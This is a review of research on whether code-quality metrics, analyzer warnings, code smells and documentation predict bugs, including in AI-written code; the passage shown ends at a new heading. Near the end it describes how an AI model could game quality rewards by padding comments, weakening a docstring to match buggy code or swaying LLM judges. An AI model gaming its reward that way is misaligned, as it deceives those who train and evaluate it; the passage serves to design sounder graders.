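The company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to reflect how hard code is to understand. The metric adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow of the code, such as a loop or a condition, and an extra point for each level of nesting. A loop with an `if` inside it therefore scores three points, one for the loop and two for the `if`. A `switch` statement adds one point however many cases it has, whereas cyclomatic complexity rises with every case.

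In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) combined data from ten earlier studies of how people understand code, covering about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 snippets. They calculated the Cognitive Complexity of each snippet and compared it with each study's results.

| Measure of understanding | Studies | Average correlation | Range across studies |
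|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Opinion of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

People took longer to read code with high Cognitive Complexity and thought it was harder, but they weren't consistently worse at answering questions about it. In at least one study, they did clearly better on the more complex code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think people probably compensate for difficult code by spending more time. If so, complexity would cause more mistakes mainly when readers don't take the extra time, as might happen in a hurried code review.

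The link with time could partly be another effect of code length, which these correlations don't control for. The evidence also overlaps with the studies above, because two of the ten datasets are Buse and Weimer's ratings and the understandability data from Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues.

### Finding bugs in readable and unreadable code

Researchers can test whether readability itself helps people catch mistakes by writing a program in a more readable and a less readable version, putting the same bug in both, and comparing how often people find it. Such experiments are less common than opinion surveys. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021), a review of studies that compare ways of writing code, counted 30 in which people gave their opinion and 15 in which they had to act on the code.

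Lubo Argumedo (2019), in *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión*, used 275 participants and 32 Java methods to test two common readability rules: minimizing nesting and avoiding `do-while` loops, which check their condition at the end of each pass instead of the beginning. Both the methods that followed a rule and those that broke it included correct and buggy code.

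People needed less time with less nested code and were more confident that they had understood it. Less nesting also seemed to make them better at finding bugs, though Lubo Argumedo is more cautious about this result. Avoiding `do-while` loops made no significant difference to understanding, time, confidence or bug finding. A readability score that weighted both rules equally would therefore reward a change with no significant effect as much as one that helped.

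Experiments on naming in code have had mixed results. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers looked for defects in code with either long, descriptive names or shorter, less descriptive ones. With the descriptive names, they found a semantic defect, where the code is valid but does the wrong thing, about 14% faster. They were no faster at finding syntax errors, which break the rules of the language. Experiments comparing whole words with abbreviations have produced conflicting results on whether whole words help people find or fix faults.

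Variable names help only if they are accurate. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to work out what six methods from real software did, showing them either the original variable names or meaningless single letters. For three of the methods, the original names gave no significant advantage, because some were poor or even misleading. With only nine developers, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but it shows why the designers of a score can't assume that a descriptive name is helpful.

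Confidence is also a poor guide to whether people have spotted an error. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026), programmers judged assertions, which are statements about what must be true at some point in a program. They were right on 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

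Together, these experiments moderately support the idea that some kinds of readability help people find bugs, and the clearest benefit is speed. They are weaker evidence on whether readable code ends up with fewer defects, because they tested how well people found an existing bug and didn't count the new bugs that people introduce when they edit code. Any such benefit also depends on someone reading the code, so clear names won't help catch errors in an AI-written function that nobody reviews.

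### Readability models and AI-written code

Most readability models were trained on human-written code that people, often students, had rated, so they may not suit code from AI models. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) tested four of them in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, because developers might use such models to train AI systems to write more readable code. They had ChatGPT write 120 short Java programs and asked 390 programmers whether the programs were readable.

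The programmers hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Sergeyuk and colleagues dropped 11 programs with no clear majority and labelled the rest by majority opinion, which gave 93 readable programs and 16 unreadable ones. The model by Scalabrino and colleagues had the highest correlation with these labels, at 0.325, while the other three models were all between −0.04 and 0.04. One of those three, Posnett's three-feature model, had classified 118 of the 120 programs as readable, so it hardly distinguished between them.

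Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that the three weaker models aren't very suitable as training targets. Disagreement between programmers probably doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, because each program had about 23 ratings on average, and a majority of that many people is more stable than one person's opinion. However, the study had only 16 unreadable programs. It also had no human-written code for comparison, so the models might have done just as badly on recent human code.

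*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), a newer comparison that did include human code, used 2,735 tasks from real software and programming competitions. It found that AI-written and human-written code were about equally readable overall but had different kinds of readability problems. An overall score would miss that difference, and a model trained to raise that score could keep producing the problems that the score doesn't measure.

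## Style rules, analyzer warnings and code smells

Static analyzers give programmers more specific feedback than a single readability score. Each warning points to a line of code and the rule it breaks. Popular analyzers have hundreds of rules, and researchers can test each one for a link with faults.

### Conventions, design smells and likely bugs

The list usually mixes three kinds of rule. Conventions govern layout and naming. The ugly leap-year function breaks one by leaving out the spaces around its operators, as in `y%4==0`. Design smells are signs of poor organization, such as a "God class" that does far too much of a program's work. Likely bugs, or bug patterns, are bits of code that are probably mistakes. Hovemeyer and Pugh, in *Finding Bugs is Easy*, give this Java example:

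```java
if (c == null && c.isDisposed())
    return;
```

The variable `c` holds either an object or `null`, which means no object. Java checks the second condition only if the first is true. This code therefore calls `isDisposed` only when there is no object to call it on, which crashes the program. When `c` does hold an object, the whole condition is false and nothing happens. The programmer almost certainly meant "or" instead of "and".

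Only the likely bug can directly cause wrong behavior. The program crashes if the line runs while `c` is null, but the bug does no harm if `c` is never null or the line never runs. Adding spaces to the leap-year function can't change its answers, and a programmer can split up a God class without changing what the program does. Breaches of convention and design smells can cause errors only by leading people to make mistakes, such as misreading a cramped line or correcting one copy of duplicated code and forgetting the other.

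### How many bugs the analyzers find

Habib and Pradel, in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three popular bug detectors on code with 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. They checked each possible match by hand, because a warning near a bug may be about something else. The detectors found about 27 of the bugs and missed the other 95.5%. Each detector mostly found different bugs, so using several helps. Some of the missed bugs were close to patterns that the detectors already looked for, but others depended on what the program was supposed to do. The leap-year error is an example of the second kind, since no general rule forbids checking whether a number is divisible by 4.

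The result may understate the value of the detectors, because developers who already used an analyzer would have fixed some of the easier bugs before they could be included in the 594. *To What Extent Could We Detect Field Defects?* reported a more favorable result for hundreds of fixed defects in three open-source programs. Analyzers could have detected many of them but would still have missed a substantial share.

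*Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) describes how Mehrpour and LaToza wrote rules for problems that people had found in code reviews. With such rules, analyzers might detect up to three quarters of all bugs. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it's easier to write a rule for a bug after someone has found it.

### Coding standards and faulty lines

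Although analyzers miss most bugs, the lines they flag could still be more likely than others to contain one. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested this for MISRA C, a set of rules that a group of British car companies first published in 1998 to make C programs safer. They studied about 91,000 lines of driver software for a small card, made by the chip company NXP, that lets phones receive television. The driver's developers hadn't used a coding standard or a rule checker. If they had, they would probably have removed most of the violations before the study.

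Boogerd and Moonen followed each violation through the project's history. They counted a violation as a hit if a developer changed or deleted the flagged line while fixing a fault. About 17% of all lines were part of a fix at some point, so a rule that flagged lines at random would have a hit rate of about 17%.

The code broke 72 of the standard's 141 rules. Nine of the 72 had a hit rate that Boogerd and Moonen considered significantly better than chance, and 29 had no hits at all. Some of the nine may still be due to chance, because four of them had only two violations each, one of which was a hit, and two lines picked at random would include at least one hit about 30% of the time. The most convincing of the nine is a rule against statements that have no effect, which had 258 violations and a hit rate of 26%. Such a statement is often a sign of a bug. For example, a programmer who writes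 `x == 5;` instead of `x = 5;` compares the two values and discards the result.

The method probably misses some real links between violations and faults. Like SZZ, it can't trace fixes that only add lines, and some violations may have pointed to faults that nobody had found yet.

The results also varied between projects. Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the test on a larger NXP project, a component of its television software. Of the 88 violated rules, 10 predicted which lines would be faulty. Only one of those 10, which requires a function's declaration to be visible wherever the code calls the function, had also done so in the first project. Boogerd and Moonen suggest that a team start with a few rules and add others once they have predicted faults in the team's own code.

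In the second project, 30% of the lines had a violation, and a single rule, apparently the ban on comments that begin with `//`, produced 83% of all violations. The compiler ignores comments, so these violations can't affect what the program does. Yet a model rewarded for having few warnings could gain most by changing its comment style.

Boogerd and Moonen also argue that enforcing the whole standard could add faults. Any edit can introduce a new fault, and an earlier study by Adams estimated the chance at 15%. Suppose a rule has 100 violations, of which 5 involve a fault. Fixing all 100 would remove at most 5 faults and, at Adams's rate, add about 15. By this reasoning, 61 of the 72 rules in the first project would add more faults than they removed.

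The 15% is probably too high for most style fixes, however. Adams measured fault repairs, which tend to be harder than renaming a variable, and an automatic formatter can add missing spaces with almost no risk. The argument is more convincing for rules that require programmers to rewrite working logic.

### SonarQube's "bugs"

SonarQube, an analyzer that more than 85,000 organizations have adopted, sorts most of its rules into bugs, code smells and security vulnerabilities. According to its documentation, a bug is something wrong in the code that will soon cause a fault. The code-smell rules cover design problems, such as long methods, and conventions, such as where to put a closing brace.

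Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019), in *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*, tested these labels on 33 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. They took a snapshot of each project every six months and collected 200,893 class records, about half of which had at least one warning. They used the SZZ algorithm to count each class's faults and divided that count by the class's lines of code.

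The study compared the two groups using Cliff's delta. If every class without warnings is paired with every class that has some, delta is the share of pairs in which the clean class has more faults per line, minus the share in which the flagged class has more. Delta was −0.005, so the flagged class was worse only slightly more often than the clean one. For classes with a "bug" warning, it was −0.004.

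Delta would be tiny even if the warnings were useful, because at least three quarters of the classes had no faults in a given period, so most pairs are ties. If 2% of flagged classes and 1% of clean ones had a fault, delta would be only about −0.01, even though a flagged class would be twice as likely to have one. The study is good evidence that warnings can't separate faulty classes from sound ones, but it doesn't rule out a moderate difference in risk.

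Lenarduzzi and colleagues looked at each rule separately and found that at most one of the 36 "bug" rules was associated with more faults. Two of the code smell rules were also associated with more faults, and one of them concerns the position of a closing brace. Moving a brace to another line can't create a fault in Java, so that association probably reflects chance or the habits of particular teams.

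A second study began with four companies whose developers didn't believe that SonarQube's "bugs" led to real faults. In *Are SonarQube Rules Inducing Bugs?*, Lenarduzzi, Lomio and colleagues used 39,518 commits from 21 projects. They trained machine learning models to predict, from the rules a commit broke, whether it introduced a fault. To see how much each rule mattered, they removed that rule, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell.

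Only 25 of the 202 rules had any noticeable link with faults, and those links were fairly weak. The "bug" rules were generally poor indicators of faults. This method can underrate rules that overlap, because if two rules flag the same commits, removing either one has little effect on the model. The two studies also aren't independent, since all 21 projects were among the earlier study's 33. Apache projects review their code strictly, so developers may have caught the most dangerous problems before the code reached the version history. The "bug" label might be a better guide in unreviewed code.

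### Flawed names

Naming rules could plausibly affect errors, because descriptive names sometimes help readers find bugs faster. In *Exploring the Influence of Identifier Names on Code Quality* (2010), Butler, Wermelinger and colleagues checked the names in about 65,000 methods from eight Java projects for flaws such as odd capitalization, words that aren't in a dictionary, and too much or too little length. Flawed names were associated with lower-quality code.

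Butler and colleagues measured quality by FindBugs warnings, cyclomatic complexity, the maintainability index and Buse and Weimer's readability score. They didn't count reported bugs, so their results only link naming to other proxies for quality. Method length could also explain part of the association, since longer methods contain more names and tend to do worse on the other measures.

Rules of this kind check the form of a name but not its meaning. The rule against short names flags any name under eight characters that isn't on a list of exceptions. It would flag `f` in the ugly leap-year function, but it would also flag `year` in the tidy one and accept `y`, which is on the list. A Java version of the tidy function could be named `isLeapYear`, which is long enough to pass the rule but misdescribes what the function does.

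### Scores that combine smells

Single rules mostly have weak links with faults, but a score that combines many smells might do better. In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) tested one such score, Code Health, on 30,737 files from 39 private codebases in 14 programming languages. Code Health runs from 1 to 10 and takes account of smells such as God classes, overgrown methods and duplicated code. They compared it with the number of defects that developers had recorded in an issue tracker and fixed over 6 to 12 months. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

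| Code Health | Files | Defects per file | Share of all defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (8 to 10) | 27,352 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Warning (4 to 8) | 3,035 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Alert (1 to 4) | 350 | 3.70 | 12% |

Files in the alert category had about 15 times as many defects as healthy files. The comparison uses defects that developers reported in commercial software, which researchers rarely get to study. Alert files made up about 1% of the code files but contained 12% of the defects. Developers also took more than twice as long, on average, to resolve an issue in an alert file.

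But the comparison of defects didn't control for file size. A God class is large almost by definition, so the alert files were probably much longer than the healthy ones. If they were ten times as long, they would have only about 1.5 times as many defects per line. Tornhill and Borg did find that Code Health predicted the time taken to resolve issues better than lines of code did, but they didn't test this for the number of defects. They also acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, with many defects making the code worse. Repeated hurried fixes, for example, may leave a file messy.

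Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates Code Health. Borg is affiliated with a research institute and a university. The codebases belong to CodeScene's customers, and the selection criteria are confidential, so it's hard to know how typical the codebases are. Tornhill and Borg did publish anonymized data that other researchers can reanalyze.

A year later, Brown and Greer, in *Software Code Smells and Defects*, found only a weak correlation between smells and defects. They used SonarQube to count the smells in four open-source projects in various languages, and counted one defect in a file for each pull request (a proposed set of changes) that edited it. Many pull requests add features instead of fixing bugs, so they may partly have measured how often files change, a risk they recognize. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had found more defects in classes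 with more smells, but some had found no difference.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because Alert files are so rare that they have little effect on a correlation across all files. Code Health can pick out a few terrible files, but the averages and standard deviations in *Code Red* imply that its three categories explain only about 8% of the variation in defects between files, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29.

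### Looking for causes

None of these results shows that removing a smell prevents bugs. According to Lenarduzzi and colleagues, Falessi and colleagues tried to estimate the benefit by training models to predict faults in an industrial project, then applying them to a version of the code without the SonarQube violations. Falessi's team concluded that developers could have avoided 20% of the faults. But the estimate assumes that the violations caused the faults the models learned to predict, which is in doubt.

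In *Follow Your Nose*, Amit, Ben Ezra and Feitelson (2021) tested more carefully whether smells have the properties that a cause of bugs should have. They checked 31,687 Java files from 677 GitHub repositories against 151 rules from the analyzer CheckStyle. They call all of the rules smells, though many are conventions. Their main measure was the share of a file's commits that fixed bugs. They identified bug fixes from the wording of the commit messages, using a method that Amit and Feitelson had found to be 93% accurate.

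Amit and colleagues required a smell to pass five tests. As a check, they repeated the tests after replacing each file's share of bug fixes with a random number. The table shows how many of the 151 smells passed.

| Test | Bug fixes | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Files with the smell have more bug fixes than average | 105 | 48 |
| The smell is rarest in the best quarter of files and most common in the worst | 89 | 30 |
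| Files that lose some of the smell are more likely to improve | 111 | 62 |
| The link holds for files by the same developer in the same repository | 113 | 73 |
| The link holds within short, medium and long files | 53 | 32 |
| All five | 27 | 4 |

The 27 smells that passed all five tests are 18% of the total, and none of them is a naming rule. Comparison with the random numbers suggests that a few of the 27 passed by luck. File length was the hardest test. Of the 49 smells that failed only one test, 73% failed the file-length test, and high cyclomatic complexity was one of these.

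When Amit and colleagues required a stronger effect, only five smells and none of the random results met the threshold. One of the five is code that catches every kind of error at once, which can hide unexpected problems. Another is assigning a new value to a method's parameter, so that the same name means different things at different points. The other three are having many possible paths through a method, using unnecessary parentheses, and importing functions in a way that hides where they come from.

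Even a smell that passes every test may not cause bugs. Three of the 27 rules were about spacing, including the one that the ugly leap-year function breaks, and spacing doesn't affect what these Java programs do. Cramped code may mislead the people who edit it, or developers in a hurry may both leave out spaces and make more mistakes. Comparing files by the same developer can't rule out the second explanation, because a person may be careful one week and rushed the next.

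The smells were also weak predictors. Among files with a given smell, usually around 30% were in the worst quarter for bug fixes, and never more than 39%, against 25% of all files. Files with none of the 27 smells were about 1.5 times as likely as files in general to have no bug fixes all year (44% had none), but 24% of them were still in the worst quarter.

Amit and colleagues propose an experiment to remove a chosen smell from real code and see whether bugs become rarer. Ordinary projects provide few examples of such removals because developers mostly fix the easy warnings. In a typical year, they removed unused imports from 42% of the files that had them, but removed catch-all error handling, one of the five strongest smells, from only 4%.

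## Comments and documentation

Some analyzer rules require programmers to document their code. Comments, like spacing, don't affect how a program runs, but they can describe it incorrectly.

"Well documented" can mean that code has many comments, that it has a description everywhere the rules require one, or that its descriptions match what the code does.

### A good docstring on a wrong function

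In Python, the description at the top of a function is its docstring. Here is the tidy leap-year function with a fuller one.

```python
def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
    """Return True if year is a leap year.

    A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that
    century years must also be divisible by 400.
    """
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Five of the seven lines are documentation, and a tool that looks for a docstring will find one. The problem appears only when someone compares the text with the code. By the rule in the docstring, 1900 isn't a leap year, but the function returns `True` for it.

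The fuller docstring makes the error easier to find because readers no longer have to remember the rule about century years. But it helps only those who check the last line of code against it. Readers who trust the docstring without checking will be more confident than before that the function handles 1900 correctly.

Agreement between text and code doesn't guarantee correctness either. With the docstring "Return True if year is divisible by 4", the text and code would agree, but the function would still be wrong. Agreement is evidence of correctness only if the text describes what the function is supposed to do.

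### Counting comments

A common measure of documentation is the comment ratio, roughly the share of a program's lines that are comments. *Quality analysis of source code comments* (2013) calls this measure insufficient, partly because it also counts copyright notices and commented-out code.

Even with a cleaner count, a quality score that rewards comments has a bigger problem, because heavily commented code tends to have more faults. Hirohisa Aman of Ehime University in Japan has studied this in a series of papers. *Lines of Comments as a Noteworthy Metric for Analyzing Fault-Proneness in Methods* (Aman, Amasaki and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many comments a Java method would normally contain, given its size and complexity. Methods with more comments than that were about 1.6 to 2.8 times more likely to be faulty. Since the estimate allows for size, the length of the methods doesn't explain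 the result. Unlike cyclomatic complexity, the comment count was still clearly linked to faults.

A year later, in *Local Variables with Compound Names and Comments*, Aman, Amasaki and colleagues studied 1,872 mostly short methods from nine open-source Java projects. They recorded the comments inside each method's first version and the name of the local variable that stayed valid over the most lines, then searched later commit messages for bug fixes. A compound name is one like `numberOfItems`. The table shows the share of methods that later needed a fix.

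| Variable name | No comments | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four letters | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Longer, not compound | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| Compound | 21.1% | 25.2% |
| All methods | 17.0% | 20.9% |

The overall gap is small, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 5% of the time. The 2015 result is stronger evidence, but the later study helps rule out the explanation that programmers added the comments while fixing the bugs, because its comments come from the first version.

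Aman and colleagues suggest that people comment code when they expect others to find it hard to understand. They cite Martin Fowler's remark that comments can act as "deodorant" for smelly code. Similarly, variables with complicated jobs tend to get long names, which might explain why methods containing variables with compound names needed more fixes. In the experiments on naming, descriptive names helped people find bugs faster, so a name can help readers and still be a sign of risky code.

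Burhandenny, Aman and Kawahara found some support for this explanation. Because programmers differ in how much they usually comment, the researchers adjusted each method's cyclomatic complexity according to how abnormal its comment density was. Across 103,246 methods, this improved predictions of which methods would change a lot, but only by about 3.4%, and many changes aren't bug fixes. The explanation doesn't fit every kind of comment. *Examining the impact of self admitted technical debt on software quality* found no clear relationship in five projects between defects and comments in which developers admit to taking a shortcut.

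The evidence in this section does not suggest that deleting comments would make code safer. In an early experiment by Woodfield and colleagues, 48 programmers understood commented code better than uncommented code. In *Attributes Influencing the Reading and Comprehension of Source Code*, Ribeiro and Travassos (2018) also found that comments helped readers understand code in their own study of 38 students, although they list documentation among the attributes on which earlier research disagrees.

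If Aman's explanation is right, the number of comments helps predict faults only because people choose where to put them. When an AI model comments every function, whether by default or because it was trained with a reward for comments, the comments don't distinguish the hard parts. The link between comments and faults in human code may therefore be a poor guide to AI-written code.

### Checking that documentation exists

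Java programmers describe a method in a Javadoc comment, a block of text above the method. The block has a tag for each input, one for the value the method returns and one for each error it can raise. A simple program can check that the tags are there and match the method's first line, without interpreting the text.

Khamis and colleagues built such a checker, JavadocMiner, in 2010. It also rates the quality of the comments' language. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for two large Java programs, ArgoUML and Eclipse. Modules with better scores had fewer reported defects, whereas Aman found more defects in code with more comments.

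The two findings can both be true because they concern different kinds of comments. Aman counted comments that programmers chose to write inside a method, whereas Javadoc explains the method to people who use it, and projects often require it. Radmanesh and colleagues warn that the correlation could also reflect unmeasured factors, which might include how careful a team is.

Developers now use similar checks to grade documentation written by AI. *CelloAI Benchmarks* (2026) calculates the share of expected input and return tags that an AI assistant fills in, but acknowledges that this doesn't show whether the text is meaningful. So the benchmark also compares the text with an expert's comment, by converting both into vectors and measuring how closely the vectors' directions match. A comment can score well on similarity and still be wrong, since changing "must also be divisible by 400" to "need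 not be divisible by 400" reverses the rule but keeps most of the words.

### How often text and code disagree

Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, checked 1,991 functions from 20 open-source projects in four programming languages for disagreements between documentation and code. They distinguish direct mismatches, where the text contradicts the code, from over-promises, where the text describes something the code doesn't do. The leap-year function above is an over-promise, because the century rule is in the docstring but not in the code. They found a real example in pandas, a popular Python library. One function's documentation describes storing a value after every successful use of a certain tool, but the function only switches a setting and empties a list.

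Xu and colleagues confirmed by hand that at least 11% of the functions had one of these two kinds of error. The true share is probably higher, because they checked only the functions their tool had flagged.

A disagreement between documentation and code shows that something is wrong, but not which of the two is at fault. In 2007, Tan and colleagues used the tool iComment to find 60 disagreements in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, mostly about when code should lock shared data. According to Radmanesh and colleagues, 33 were bugs in the code and 27 were bad comments. If that ratio held for the functions in *DocPrism*, about 6% of them would contain a bug that contradicts the function's documentation, though locking may not be typical of code in general.

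### Outdated comments and later bugs

Many disagreements between comments and code arise when somebody changes the code and forgets to update the comment. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the full history of 1,500 Java projects and found that only 13% to 20% of code changes came with a change to a related comment. Most of the other changes probably didn't need one, but some did. In bitcoinj, a Bitcoin library, a developer fixed a misspelled setting that had stopped connection timeouts from working. An example in a comment kept the misspelling, so anyone who copied it would have brought the bug back.

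In 2012, Ibrahim and colleagues used FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse to test whether outdated comments lead to bugs, which Wen and colleagues didn't measure. They called a change inconsistent if it altered only the code or only its comment. Adding the number of inconsistent changes to a statistical model significantly improved its predictions of future bugs. According to Wen and colleagues' account of the results, the risk was higher when developers broke a local habit, such as always updating the comments in a particular part of the program.

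That definition ignores whether the comment is accurate. A change that computes the same result faster would count as inconsistent, even though it needs no new comment. Fixing a typo in a false comment could make the comment count as up to date. According to *Relationships about commenting the code and software bugs* (2012), a blog post about the study, inconsistent changes were twice as common as consistent ones in FreeBSD. Many of the inconsistent changes were probably harmless.

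Radmanesh and colleagues tried to judge the meaning as well. They used the SZZ algorithm to find bug-introducing commits in eight Apache projects, and compared a random sample of them with an equal number of other commits. They collected the methods changed in each commit or in the week before it, and asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether the description above each method still matched its code.

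The odds that a changed method came from a bug-introducing commit were 1.52 times as high if its description no longer matched the code. In this sample, 60% of the methods with outdated descriptions came from bug-introducing commits, compared with 50% of the others. The odds ratio ranged from 0.72 to 2.68 across the eight projects.

The link between outdated comments and bugs faded quickly. With a two-week window the odds ratio was 1.14, and for the earlier of the two weeks alone it was 0.95, essentially no link. Radmanesh and colleagues conclude that outdated comments are most likely to cause bugs soon after they become outdated.

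The bug itself may instead create the disagreement, an explanation that fits the data at least as well. Suppose a programmer accidentally deletes the century rule from a correct leap-year function and leaves the docstring alone. That commit introduces a bug and makes the docstring "outdated", though the docstring is right and misled nobody. If the link arose mainly because outdated comments mislead people, it should last longer than a week, because a false comment can mislead people until somebody corrects it. Outdated comments do sometimes cause bugs, and Tan and colleagues found two cases in Mozilla, but this study can't show how often.

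The odds ratio is also less certain than the sample size suggests. The study compared about 76,500 pairs of old and new methods, but its sampling rule implies that they came from at most about 1,100 commits, so a few very large commits could have strongly influenced the ratio. Radmanesh and colleagues don't report adjusting for commit size, and a large, hurried commit is more likely both to introduce a bug and to leave a comment out of date.

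### Comments written by AI models

When a person writes the comment and an AI model writes the code, or the reverse, the comment and the code can be checked against each other, but this check is only as reliable as the comment. For *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024), Kang, Milliken and Yoo had three language models describe 180 Java methods written by people, and checked all 540 descriptions by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's descriptions contained a false statement, compared with a third for GPT-3 and at least half for StarCoder. One false statement was that a method would raise an error if an input wasn't positive, when the code plainly returned a special "not a number" value instead. These models are old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

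*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined 23,247 summaries that AI coding agents attached to their pull requests and found that 1.7% matched the code changes poorly. For GitHub Copilot, the figure was 8.7%. The study used a similarity score to find the poor matches, so it could have missed summaries that use the right words but get a detail wrong.

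### The cost of checking agreement

Kang and colleagues tried nine automatic methods for spotting the false descriptions, including measures of similarity to the human-written comment and tools built to detect disagreements. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

Asking a language model directly whether documentation matches the code can produce far too many warnings. When Xu and colleagues did this, GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of functions, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code. Their own tool ignores such omissions and flagged only 17% of functions, but more than a third of its warnings were still wrong. On an artificial dataset that paired comments with code from a different version of the same program, 83% of the warnings from another tool, C4RLLaMA, were correct, but this fell to 8% on real Java functions.

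Running the code is a better way to check a description. Kang and colleagues had a language model write tests from the description alone, then ran them on the method. Accurate descriptions led to clearly more passing tests than inaccurate ones. For the leap-year function, the fuller docstring would probably lead to a test that expects `False` for 1900, which the function would fail. *METAMON* (2025) starts from the code instead, using generated tests to record what a program does and then asking a language model whether the documentation matches.

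Of the three measures, only agreement between the text and the code bears directly on whether the code is right, and it takes by far the most work to check. A short script can count comments or find missing docstrings instantly, but checking agreement properly takes much the same work as checking correctness, because someone has to write tests, run them and decide whether the text or the code is wrong.

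The two measures that are easy to compute are therefore attractive as rewards for an AI model, but the model can raise both by adding text without changing the code, and comments can also sway LLM judges. A reward for agreement between the code and the docstring can also be gamed if the model writes both. The model could fix the leap-year function, but it could also cut the century rule from the docstring or write something too vague to be false, such as "Check the year." To prevent this, the grader has to compare the code with the original request instead of the model's own description.

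## Quality scores and correctness in AI-written code

Three studies from 2026 tested AI-written programs for correctness and scored their quality. The relationship between the two ranged from almost none to nearly perfect.

### Three results that seem to conflict

*Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) tested four models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3) on 85 short C# tasks. It measured correctness as the share of tests a solution passed, and quality with a composite score that is higher for code with features such as low complexity, shallow nesting and conventional names. Across the 340 solutions, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.075.

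*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Programs that passed the tests had a higher maintainability index and fewer maintainability warnings from SonarQube than programs that failed, but they were also longer. Across models, those that solved more problems tended to write longer and more complex code, with more style warnings.

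Kadam tested thirteen current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on contest problems published after their training. Models that solved more problems wrote code with fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.96.

The C# result is weak evidence that quality and correctness are unrelated, because only 16 of the 340 solutions failed any tests. Even if those 16 had scored one standard deviation lower on quality than the rest, the correlation would have been only about 0.2.

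The composite score also counts correctness as one of its five parts, which pushes the correlation up. GPT-4's six failed solutions averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with 40 for its successful ones, but lost correctness marks account for about 10 points of that gap, which is 17 points before rounding. Gemini's two failed solutions averaged 44, higher than its overall average of 40, despite losing marks for correctness. Two programs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that wrong code can score well on the other four parts.

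### How averages can mislead

The studies also differ in that Ghalandarian and colleagues correlated scores for single programs, whereas Kadam correlated averages for whole models. To see how much this can matter, suppose three models each write 100 programs, and an analyzer labels each program clean or messy.

| Model | Clean programs | Clean programs that pass | Messy programs that pass | Overall pass rate |
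|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 30% |
| B | 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60% |
| C | 80 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90% |
| All three | 150 | 108 of 150 (72%) | 72 of 150 (48%) | 60% |

Across the three models, the share of clean programs and the pass rate have a correlation of exactly 1. Within each model, the correlation between being clean and passing is 0, because clean and messy programs pass equally often. Pooling all 300 programs gives a correlation of about 0.24, because a clean program is more likely to have come from model C.

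A correlation of −0.96 between model averages can therefore occur even if the quality and correctness of individual programs are only weakly linked, or not linked at all. Averaging over hundreds of programs cancels out most of the differences between individual programs and leaves mainly the differences between models.

### General ability

In the invented example, model C is better than model A at everything. Its greater general ability raises both its pass rate and its share of clean programs, much as file size raises both complexity and the number of defects in human-written code.

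Kadam's method makes this explanation likely for the real models too. The issue counts came from a different set of tasks than the pass rates, so no program contributed to both averages. The correlation must come from a difference between models that carries over from one set of tasks to another.

The correlation is still about −0.93 without the three models that solved the fewest problems, so it doesn't depend on a few weak models. But there are only thirteen models, and some are closely related. Even if they were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation across all thirteen would run from about −0.99 to −0.87.

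Part of the shared ability may be skill at following instructions. The prompts for the tasks used to count issues already included a quality requirement, such as a naming style or a length limit, so a model that follows instructions well would have an advantage. General ability also doesn't improve every property of code. The pass rate correlated only weakly (0.22 and 0.15) with two measures of how efficiently the code ran.

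Correctness and quality can also be strongly correlated across models when the differences in quality are fairly small. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70% of the contest problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 22%, but their code had 21 and 29 issues per thousand lines, respectively.

Better models had fewer issues in Kadam's data but more style warnings in the LiveCodeBench data, partly because Huang and colleagues counted warnings per program and the better models wrote longer programs. The tasks also matter. When Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, whose problems are short, the better models had fewer warnings and a higher maintainability index, and their tendency to write longer code was weaker.

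### Why wrong programs can look simpler

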